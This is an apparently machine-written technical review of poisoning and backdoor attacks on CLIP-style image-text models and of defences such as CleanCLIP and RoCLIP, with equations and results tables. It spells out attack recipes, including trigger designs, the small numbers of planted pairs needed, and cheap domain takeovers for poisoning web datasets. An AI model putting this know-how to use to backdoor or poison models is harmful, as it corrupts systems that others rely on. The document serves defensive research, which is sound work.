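# Pretraining CLIP-style vision-language models on web data that may be poisoned

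## How image-text contrastive training works and what a poisoned pair does

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training a vision model on images and the text published beside them on the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained their models on 400 million image-caption pairs. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from collections such as ImageNet, in which people had sorted more than a million photographs into 1,000 categories by hand. A CLIP-style model doesn't need such labels because it learns from captions, which are plentiful on the web.

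Nobody checks the captions in this web data, so anyone who can post an image with text next to it may end up contributing to the next training set. Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that as few as three false pairs among 3 million can be enough to control how the trained model labels a chosen image. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed ways to train on unchecked data without learning the planted labels. Most of these defences interfere with a single formula, the contrastive loss.

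### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A final linear layer on each side gives both vectors the same number of entries, so that images and captions share one space. The model then scales every vector to magnitude 1, so that only direction matters. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their inner product because both have magnitude 1. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

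Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs the model computes all $N \times N$ similarities between images and captions, of which $N$ belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. Write $z_j^I$ for the vector of image $j$ and $z_j^T$ for the vector of its caption. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

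The first half of the loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question, with all $N$ captions in the batch as the options. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1. The second half does the same for each caption, with the images as the options. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every image had 32,767 wrong options. The poisoning experiments use much smaller batches, often 512 or 1,024.

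The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ stretches the differences between similarities before the exponential turns them into probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01.

What the loss does to a given image follows from its derivatives, which Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out for a loss of the same form as the image half above. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$, and $P_{i,j}$ the probability that the model gives to that caption. Then

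$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{i,i}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\neq i}P_{i,k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{i,j}} = \frac{1}{\tau}P_{i,j}\quad (j\neq i)$$

Gradient descent on the loss moves the image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of all the other captions in the batch. The weight of the pull equals the total weight of the pushes, and the strongest push comes from the wrong caption that the model currently scores as most similar to the image.

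### One batch, honest and poisoned

Take three pairs, with invented similarities from a partly trained model and a temperature of 0.1.

| | "a cat asleep on a sofa" | "a kitten in a basket" | "waves on an empty beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| kitten photo | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| beach photo | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

For the cat photo, dividing the similarities by 0.1 and taking exponentials gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The right caption gets a probability of 0.71, for a loss of 0.35. The pull towards that caption has a strength of about 2.9. Nearly all of the opposing push, 2.6, comes from the kitten caption, and the rest comes from the beach caption.

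Suppose an attacker has swapped the cat photo's caption for "a red truck parked at the kerb", which has a similarity of 0.00 to all three photos. The exponentials for the cat photo become 1, 7.4 and 1. The truck caption, which the loss treats as correct, has a probability of only 0.11, and the loss for this image rises to 2.24. The pull towards the truck caption has a strength of 8.9, three times the pull towards the correct caption before the swap, and 7.9 of the push is away from the kitten caption. The loss therefore moves the cat photo towards trucks and specifically away from cats. Over the whole batch, the loss rises from 0.26 to 0.66, and the false pair accounts for 84% of the new total.

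*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning (2022)* gives the same result for the image vector itself: the downhill direction is the vector of its own caption minus a weighted average of the other captions in the batch. In the example that comes to

$$z_{\text{truck}} - (0.88\,z_{\text{kitten}} + 0.12\,z_{\text{beach}})$$

The honest batch has the same weights, 0.88 and 0.12, with the cat caption in first place, so the attacker has changed only where the image is pulled. Lowering the temperature to 0.07 raises the kitten caption's share of the push from 88% to 95%.

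Training could lower the loss just as well by moving the truck caption towards the cat photo, which is of little use to an attacker who wants the photo mislabelled. Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the same image with many different captions about the target label, so that moving the one image is easier than moving every caption.

### From a false association to a wrong label

A CLIP-style model can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images the model classifies correctly. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet. Models in the poisoning literature are far weaker because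 they are trained on far less data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) reports about 19% for a model trained on 3 million pairs.

The other common test is the linear probe. The tester freezes the image encoder, computes vectors for a labelled set of images, and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier's accuracy measures how well the image vectors separate the classes, without using the text encoder.

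Zero-shot classification is more exposed than a linear probe because it uses the same inner product that the contrastive loss trains. If training has moved the cat photo's vector close to those of many truck captions, it is also close to the vector for "A photo of a truck.", so the classifier labels the cat a truck. A linear probe learns its class boundaries from labelled images that the attacker never touched, so the attack carries over only if the cat photo's vector is also close to those of actual truck images. For attacks on a single image, Carlini and Terzis found that the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With a planted trigger, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while the probe was not, and they left the reason open.

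### The attacks

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image $x'$ and a wrong label, then plants pairs $(x', c)$, where each $c$ is a caption about that label. The attacker can get these captions by searching the training data for every caption that contains the label, or by filling in the 80 prompt templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for zero-shot use. Adding a little random noise to each copy of the image gets it past filters that remove exact duplicates.

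A backdoor is more general because it works on any image that carries the attacker's trigger. The attacker adds the same trigger to many different images and pairs them with captions about the target label. The trigger is the only thing the images have in common, so the model learns to associate it with that label. Bansal and colleagues compared the embeddings of 500 ImageNet images with and without a trigger. The average cosine similarity between an image and its triggered copy was 0.8 in a clean model and about 0.19 in a backdoored model, where the triggered copies formed their own cluster.

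Four kinds of backdoor recur in the tests of defences:

- BadNet is a small visible patch, named after the work of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, whose street-sign classifier took a stop sign with a special sticker for a speed limit.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a faint pattern, such as random noise or a Hello Kitty drawing, into the image.
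- WaNet bends the image slightly and smoothly, a change that people rarely notice, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found.
- The label-consistent attack, from Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that no label is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues adapted these attacks from ordinary image classification to captioned images. For the first three, they added the trigger to 1,500 random images and replaced the captions with sentences about bananas. For the label-consistent version, they chose 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the captions unchanged. A defence that looks for mismatches between images and captions would find little evidence of the label-consistent attack.

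The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered test inputs that get the attacker's label. For backdoors, testers usually stamp the trigger on a few hundred images or more. The rates for targeted poisoning are much coarser. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many the attack succeeded on, which takes a lot of compute. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) instead targeted 16 images in one training run in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced the defence RoCLIP. With 16 images, a success rate of 93.75% means the attack worked on 15 and 12.5% means it worked on two, so a gap of about six points between two defences can be a difference of one image.

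### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training data and may know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. The attacker cannot change the training run or control how people use the model afterwards. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman allow up to 1% of the dataset to be poisoned in their 2023 paper. In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024), which presents their next defence, SafeCLIP, they lower the limit to 0.05% for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for backdoors.

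The threat model assumes a well-informed attacker, but the standard attacks above are all older than the defences, and none uses knowledge of which defence is running. A defence's good score against them is therefore weaker evidence that it works than the threat model might suggest.

Poison rates look tiny as percentages, so they are easier to judge as counts. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, a rate of 0.0001% is 3 poisoned pairs and 0.01% is 300. In a dataset of 1 million pairs, 0.05% is 500 and 0.15% is 1,500, a number one person could plausibly post.

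The poisoning rate also depends on whether it counts the planted pairs for one target image or for all of them. In the 2023 tests, the moderate attack paired each of the 16 target images with its own set of 50 captions. In a dataset of a million pairs, that is 0.005% for one target, or 800 pairs (0.08%) for all 16. The stronger attacks used 100 to 10,000 captions per target, and the paper lists their rates as 0.01% to 1%, which fits a count for one target. The 2024 figure of 0.05% could be either kind of count. In a million pairs, it means 500 planted pairs in total (about 31 per target) if it covers all 16 targets, or 8,000 in total if it applies to each.

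### The training sets

Nobody in this literature retrains a model on 400 million pairs to test a defence. Four much smaller sets do most of the work.

| Training set | Pairs | Where the captions come from | 0.05% of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (Conceptual Captions) | 3,318,333, usually rounded to 3 million | text attached to web images, cleaned automatically | about 1,500 |
| CC1M | 1,000,000 | random sample of CC3M | 500 |
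| MSCOCO | about 80,000 | one of five human-written captions per image | about 40 |
| Visual Genome | about 108,000 | five descriptions of image regions, joined together | about 54 |

CC3M is the closest to the real situation. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a fully automatic pipeline that collected the pairs from billions of web pages. The pipeline discards captions that image classifiers cannot match to the picture, and it replaces names with general terms, so that a named film star becomes "actor". CC3M is therefore cleaner than a raw web crawl, but its filters were not designed to stop an attacker.

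The captions in the other two sets do not come from the web. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five captions for each of 82,783 training images, and Yang and colleagues keep one of the five at random. Visual Genome, which Stanford University hosts, has 108,077 images and 5.4 million descriptions of regions within them. For each image, the SafeCLIP experiments merge five of these descriptions into one caption. Both sets are a somewhat artificial test of a defence, because nearly every unpoisoned caption describes its image, which is not true on the web.

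## Few poisoned pairs suffice, and early repairs fail during pretraining, 2021 to 2023

Early poisoning attacks targeted classifiers trained on labelled datasets that people had reviewed. To get past the reviewers, researchers designed attacks that changed images too subtly for a person to notice. These attacks had to poison about 1% of the training data on average. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so poisoning 1% of them would mean planting 4 million.

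Web data removes this obstacle because, as Carlini and Terzis pointed out in 2021, nobody reads the captions before training, and automatic cleaning removes only duplicates and obvious noise. An attacker can therefore attach a plainly false caption to an ordinary photo. Checking every pair by hand would restore the obstacle, but web data is attractive because nobody has to do that. Carlini and Terzis used existing attack techniques and measured how few poisoned pairs these attacks need when nobody checks the data.

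### How few pairs it takes

For each targeted attack, they drew a random photo from the part of CC3M held back from training, chose a random ImageNet class as the wrong label, and planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. They found captions with a crude search of the training data. Most were good enough, though the search for "basketball" also returned a caption about a basketball hoop on a rural house. One model can carry several targeted attacks at once, so 32 models covered all the counts. Training each model for 30 epochs (passes over the data) took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M.

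Three poisoned pairs for one target, or 0.0001% of the dataset, produced the attacker's label 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. The 40% figure is based on 32 models and has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it is imprecise but still far above chance. Carlini and Terzis also attacked models trained on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, where 15 poisoned pairs per target succeeded 20% of the time. They concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison, though the attack worked half as often at the same poison rate.

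Backdoors took more compute to study because each model could carry only one, so every setting needed its own 32 models. Testing three poison rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs, the attack succeeded 50% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues later got much higher rates on the same dataset. Their visible patch succeeded on 95% of test images with 75 planted pairs and on 98% with 300. They trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, with batches of 128 instead of 1,024. They also trained one model for each number of planted pairs and used a single target label, "banana". It is unclear which of these differences matters most. An attack's success rate evidently depends on the training setup as well as the number of planted pairs, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

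For finer comparisons, Carlini and Terzis used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares the average similarity between two images that carry the trigger with the average similarity between two ordinary images, in standard deviations. Two random images typically had a similarity of 0.1. At a poison rate of 0.01%, two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, which is about five standard deviations higher. Eight models per setting were enough to see several patterns:

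- With 300 planted pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset grew beyond a million. Diluting the poison with clean data therefore helps little once the attacker has planted enough pairs.
- Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters and worked on some runs with 5 million. At 30 million it worked every time, with z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9.
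- A patch of 2 by 2 pixels was too small, but 4 by 4 began to work. The standard patch of 16 by 16 covers about half a percent of the image, and larger ones did no better.
- Below about 300 planted pairs, the attacker did better with the patch always in the same corner. Above that number, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor.

The result for model size is the most worrying for practice, because companies deploy larger models than those in these experiments.

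### Can an attacker get the pairs into a dataset?

Carlini and Terzis assumed that an attacker could plant pairs. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption for ten public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Most large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, so an image may have changed since it was listed. If a website's domain registration lapses, a new owner can register the domain and choose what later users download from it.

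At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.08% of CC3M, or roughly 2,600 images. The researchers bought a few expired domains to count downloads, but served no images from them. Within six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

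This attacker controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million pairs. In their own copy, they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. With 1,000 replaced images, 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the targeted image the attacker's label 60% of the time. The main text doesn't divide the 1,000 among the ten target classes. A second attack, which made a safety filter flag a harmless image as explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time. This experiment is the best evidence that the attacks also work on datasets of realistic size, although it comes from a single trained model.

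They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching CC3M and LAION-400M for addresses that had changed owner and begun to serve different images. They found one such address in CC3M, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes. LAION (2024) describes the August 2024 reissue of its largest dataset as a removal of links to suspected child sexual abuse material, which is a separate problem from poisoning.

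Strict hash checking also discards many usable images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. And a matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer indexed it. It doesn't protect against a false pair that an attacker posted before the crawl, so whoever trains the model still has to deal with such pairs.

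### Two remedies that start from something clean

The first remedies came from work on fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) attacked OpenAI's CLIP at this stage, targeting image search. To make searches for sheep return aeroplanes, they planted 125 pairs that matched descriptions of sheep with photos of aeroplanes, or 0.08% of the data. Afterwards, 86% of test queries about sheep had an aeroplane among the first five results, compared with about 1% for OpenAI's model before any fine-tuning.

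Their filter works because a false caption doesn't describe its image. They used a second CLIP model, which the attacker had not tampered with, to compute the similarity of every image to its caption. Clean pairs clustered around 0.25 and poisoned pairs around 0.15, so the researchers discarded every pair below 0.20. They suggested that in practice a trainer could choose the threshold from a small hand-labelled sample. After filtering, the average rank of the first aeroplane in the results dropped from 2 to 49, close to its rank of 51 for randomly chosen queries, and ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

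Yang, He and colleagues also found that further training on clean pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss removed their attack within 50 batches. This does not work for backdoors. When Bansal and colleagues applied the same treatment to a model backdoored with a trigger patch, the attack success rate only fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. The results probably differ because clean data contains images of sheep with captions about sheep, which contradict the first attack's false association, but no images with the trigger patch to contradict its association with "banana".

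Their own remedy, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss that compares images only with images and texts only with texts. For each image vector $z_j^I$, let $\tilde z_j^I$ be the vector of an altered copy, for example with different colours. For each caption, the altered copy might have a word replaced by a synonym. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_j^I\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_k^I\rangle/\tau)} - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^T,\tilde z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^T,\tilde z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

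and the full objective is $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, with both weights set to 1 by default. The added loss pulls each image towards its own altered copy and away from the copies of other images. Captions play no part in the image half, so it pushes the encoder to arrange images by what they look like. The ordinary contrastive loss stays in to keep images and captions aligned. Without it, the attack success rate fell below 1%, but zero-shot accuracy dropped from about 19% to between 11% and 13%.

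Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned with the full objective on 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M, about 3% of the original training data. They also tried the same objective during pretraining on the poisoned data. Their attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean pairs, ordinary loss | Fine-tuning on clean pairs, CleanCLIP's loss | Pretraining on poisoned pairs, CleanCLIP's loss |
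|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9 | 99.8 | 10.5 | 90.7 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 99.2 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.1 | 88.4 |
| Label-consistent | 83.6 | 70.1 | 11.1 | 0.01 |

CleanCLIP worked well as a repair and lowered zero-shot accuracy by at most about one point. It also worked on OpenAI's much stronger model, which the researchers had backdoored through further training. With 250,000 clean pairs, it reduced the attack success rate on that model from 95% to 17%.

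Pretraining with the same loss failed against three of the four backdoors. The exception was the label-consistent attack, perhaps because its poisoned images do show bananas, so a model that relies more on image content can match the captions without the trigger. Bansal and colleagues also adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to detect poisoned pairs during training and make the model unlearn them. It found 65% of the BadNet pairs, 54% of the Blended pairs and only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, and all four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

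### The same remedies during pretraining

Someone who trains a model from scratch on a web crawl may have neither a trustworthy model nor a verified set of pairs. In 2023, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested both remedies under that condition to compare them with RoCLIP, their own method, which matches images to similar captions from a changing pool.

For the filter, they used a million pairs from CC3M and let the model in training judge its own data. They measured similarities at epoch 1, when the gap between clean and poisoned pairs was widest. They also gave the filter an advantage that no real user would have. They knew which pairs were poisoned, and set the threshold so that it caught a chosen share of them. Even so, most thresholds threw away a large part of the clean data:

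| Poison rate | Clean pairs lost when the filter catches 75% of the poison | when it catches 85% | when it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which again appears to mean 100 pairs for each target, a filter that caught 95% of the poisoned pairs would have kept only about 123,000 of the million clean pairs.

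The researchers trained models only where the filter had discarded less than 30% of the clean data, which left the two mildest thresholds at the lowest poison rate. Both models were still poisoned. The results table lists an attack success rate of 58.3% for each, against 93.75% without a defence, but the text gives 53.84%. Neither 58.3% nor 53.84% matches a whole number of the 16 targets (they would fit 7 out of 12 and 7 out of 13), but both mean the attack worked on about half. This is not surprising, because with 50 pairs per target, a filter that catches 85% of them leaves seven or eight, and Carlini and Terzis had needed only three in a dataset three times as large.

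This test filtered the data with a model trained on that same data, whereas the original filter relies on a clean CLIP model. After one epoch, the model has not trained enough to score many correct captions above false ones, but it has already begun to learn the poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, each target image appears about 1,000 times per epoch with captions about the same wrong label, far more often than almost any correctly captioned image. This repetition probably explains why the filter does so much worse at higher rates. Longer training would improve the scoring of correct pairs, but it would also reinforce the poison.

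Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested CleanCLIP's loss by training on 100,000 pairs from CC3M, with 150 backdoored pairs (0.15%, all for one backdoor) and 15 targeted ones. The 15 could be the count for each target or for all targets together. The loss reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% with plain CLIP to 25%, while backdoors succeeded 49% of the time with either loss. The exact tie means little, since plain CLIP's backdoor success rate was 37.5% in one of their small experiments and 42.3% in another with the same nominal settings. But Bansal and colleagues had also found that the loss failed against backdoors on 3 million pairs, with far more poison and a different patch.

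When CleanCLIP repairs a finished model, it trains only on clean pairs, so the contrastive loss no longer pulls images with a trigger towards the word "banana". During pretraining on poisoned data, the contrastive loss still does this in every epoch. The added loss doesn't oppose it, because the altered copy of a triggered image usually contains the trigger too. The model can satisfy both losses by placing the image and its copy next to each other and close to the banana captions.

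Since these tests, researchers have returned to filtering before training, using other ways to score pairs in 2025 and 2026. Repair after training has also improved. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 clean images to reduce the success rates of six backdoor attacks on two image encoders to below 1%. CleanCLIP used 500,000 clean pairs and left one of those attacks at 77%. But the images *GARD* uses must all be clean, since adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised one attack's success rate from 0.8% to 19%, and adding a second raised it to 69%.

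## RoCLIP matches images to nearest-neighbour captions, 2023

Every few epochs, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption in a changing pool instead of its original caption. During such an epoch, a false caption does its image no harm unless that caption, or one like it, is the closest match. The method needs neither a trusted model nor a verified set of pairs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman presented it as the first effective defence for pretraining.

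### Why the model learns a false pair slowly

The method relies on honest pairs helping one another. When a model trains on a cat photo with a caption about a cat, it adjusts weights that it also uses for every other cat photo and every other caption about cats. A first-order approximation makes this more precise. Let $s_i$ be the similarity of image $i$ to its own caption, $\ell_j$ the loss on pair $j$, and $\theta$ the weights of both encoders. One step of gradient descent on a batch of $N$ pairs, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the similarity by about

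$$\Delta s_i \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle\nabla_\theta s_i,\nabla_\theta \ell_j\rangle$$

Each term measures how much the step for pair $j$ also raises the similarity of pair $i$. If both are clean pairs about cats, the term is usually positive, so a cat photo moves towards its caption even in batches that don't include that pair. If pair $i$ is instead a cat photo with a caption about a truck, clean cat pairs pull the photo towards cat captions, and clean truck pairs pull the caption towards truck photos. Most of the terms are then close to zero or negative, so the similarity of the mismatched pair rises more slowly than that of clean pairs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman observed that, early in training, poisoned images and captions lie apart from the clusters of similar images and captions.

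*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found a related pattern in attacks on an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos. The gradients of the poisoned examples that made the attack work moved away from those of their class. After a few epochs, before the attack took hold, they also differed greatly from one another. The paper's defence, EPIC, drops these isolated examples during training and loses fewer clean examples than a rule that drops those with the highest loss. RoCLIP also uses the isolation of poisoned examples, but it doesn't drop any examples.

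Poisoned pairs are only partly isolated in targeted poisoning. Fifty copies of one cat photo with 50 truck captions all move the photo's embedding in the same direction, so they reinforce each other even though no clean pair reinforces them. The more pairs the attacker plants, the sooner the model learns them as well as it learns clean ones. Yang and colleagues reported in their 2024 SafeCLIP paper that, at a poison rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs were inseparable from clean ones after one epoch of ordinary training. (They did not say whether that rate covers one target or all of them.) RoCLIP therefore has little time to work.

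### The algorithm

In a matching epoch, RoCLIP handles each batch of $N$ pairs as follows:

1. It alters every image at random by cropping, mirroring, blurring, changing the colours or converting to greyscale. It alters every caption by replacing words with synonyms, swapping words or deleting some.
2. The two encoders turn the altered images and captions into vectors of magnitude 1.
3. For each image vector $z_j^I$, RoCLIP searches the caption pool $\mathcal{P}$ for the nearest caption vector:

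$$z^T_{nn(j)} = \arg\min_{z_p^T\in\mathcal{P}}\lVert z_j^I - z_p^T\rVert_2$$

4. It computes the contrastive loss with the chosen caption in place of the image's own, and updates the encoders.
5. It adds the batch's $N$ original caption vectors to the end of the pool and removes the oldest $N$.

For vectors of magnitude 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\langle z_j^I, z_p^T\rangle$, so the nearest caption is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. The loss has the same form as before:

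$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z^T_{nn(j)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z^T_{nn(k)}\rangle/\tau)} - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z^T_{nn(k)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z^T_{nn(k)}\rangle/\tau)}$$

The pool is a first-in-first-out queue that starts with random captions and holds 2% as many captions as the dataset, or 20,000 for a million pairs. With batches of 512, a caption stays in the pool for about 39 batches, and the whole pool turns over about 50 times per epoch. RoCLIP adds an image's own caption to the pool only after matching the image, so in a matching epoch the pool almost never contains that caption when the image is matched.

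Matching has drawbacks even without an attacker. In the first epochs the encoders have learned little, so many matches are poor. Two cat photos in one batch may also be matched to the same caption, which the loss then treats as both right and wrong for each photo. RoCLIP therefore matches only in every $K$-th epoch and trains on the original pairs in the others, still with altered images and captions. The default is $K = 3$, so a run of 24 epochs has 8 matching epochs.

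Most of these parts came from work unrelated to security. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2021) trained a model on ImageNet photos without labels or captions. Earlier methods trained such models to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photo. Dwibedi and colleagues replaced one copy's vector with its nearest neighbour from a queue of recent image vectors, so the model also learned from other photos of similar things. This raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 71.7% to 75.6%.

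In the same year, *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to image-caption pairs, with a queue of about 64,000 captions. The method finds the nearest neighbour of each caption and trains on both, so a photo whose caption mentions vintage tractors might also be paired with another caption about vintage tractors. That design would probably strengthen a poisoning attack, because the nearest neighbour of a false truck caption is another truck caption. RoCLIP searches with the image instead, and drops the original caption for the whole epoch.

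### One photo with 50 false captions

Suppose an attacker plants one cat photo 50 times, with 50 captions about trucks, in a dataset of a million pairs. In an ordinary epoch, the model trains on the photo 50 times and pulls it towards a truck caption each time. In a matching epoch, the photo is instead paired each time with the nearest caption in a pool of 20,000. The pool holds 2% of all captions at any moment, so on average it includes one of the 50 false ones. If the pairing were random, the photo would get a false caption about once in 400 matching epochs.

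The pool also contains honest captions about trucks, so these odds are not the main protection. The attacker may well have copied the false captions from honest pairs, and matching the photo to an honest truck caption would do just as much harm. If one caption in 500 is about a truck and one in 500 is about a cat, the pool holds about 40 honest captions on each subject, and the false caption adds only one more about trucks.

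The photo's position keeps it away from all 41 truck captions, because correctly captioned cat images have been drawing it towards cat captions since training began. It would be matched with a truck caption only if it were closer to that caption than to any of the 40 about cats. If its similarity were 0.25 to the nearest cat caption and 0.10 to the nearest truck caption, it would get the cat caption, and the matching epoch would move it further towards cats. Even a poor match, such as a caption about a sofa, would interrupt the attack.

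The same rule can also help the attacker. If the ordinary epochs have already raised the photo's similarity to the nearest truck caption to 0.30, RoCLIP matches the photo to that caption, which is probably unpoisoned, and the matching epoch pulls the photo further towards trucks. Matching strengthens whichever association is already stronger, so it protects the photo only until the false association overtakes the true one.

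Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tracked the matches in a training run where a deer image had 15 false captions about trucks. Most clean images matched captions from their own category, but the deer image matched captions from categories other than trucks. Yang and colleagues also varied the pool size in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. The largest pool held more than a fifth of all captions, and so presumably about a fifth of the false ones, yet the attack still failed. This fits the view that the image's position matters more than the scarcity of false captions.

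### The ordinary epochs in between

With $K = 3$, the cat photo goes through two ordinary epochs for every matching epoch. Over 24 epochs, the poisoned captions pull it towards trucks 800 times, compared with 1,200 without the defence. Its nearest-neighbour captions pull it only half as often, 400 times.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman argue that an attack succeeds only if the model trains on the false pairs consistently. Two ordinary epochs bring the photo somewhat closer to trucks. If it is still closer to cats after that, the matching epoch moves it part of the way back before the next two ordinary epochs. Correct pairs counteract the attack in every epoch. Altering the images and captions also helps in the ordinary epochs, because the model never sees exactly the same false pair twice.

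Yang and colleagues later wrote in the SafeCLIP paper that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack on a CLIP-style model, which makes this argument look less secure. The contrastive loss gives some reason to believe them, since it pulls hardest on pairs that fit badly. If a matching epoch has just moved a poisoned cat photo back towards the cats, the next ordinary epoch pulls it strongly towards trucks.

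Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman stopped training after 24 epochs, partly because accuracy had nearly stopped improving and partly because more training made the model easier to poison. Longer training would not make poisoning easier if matching fully cancelled the effect of the ordinary epochs. RoCLIP therefore seems to delay the false association long enough to finish a 24-epoch run, but not remove it.

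### Attack results

The main experiments used CC1M, with a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network) as the image encoder and batches of 512. For targeted poisoning, the researchers chose 16 images and their false labels at random, as Carlini and Terzis had done, and gave each image 50 false captions (a poison rate of 0.005% per target).

The backdoor trigger was a 4 by 4 grid of random colours, enlarged to 16 by 16 pixels and placed in the top left corner of 150 images, a poison rate of 0.015% for this backdoor. The test used 300 ImageNet images with the same patch.

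| Attack on CC1M | Planted pairs | Matching | Success without defence | Success with RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 per target | every 3rd epoch | 93.75% | 12.5% |
| Patch backdoor | 150 | every 3rd epoch | 78% | 0% |
| Targeted | 100 per target | every 2nd epoch | 100% | 0% |
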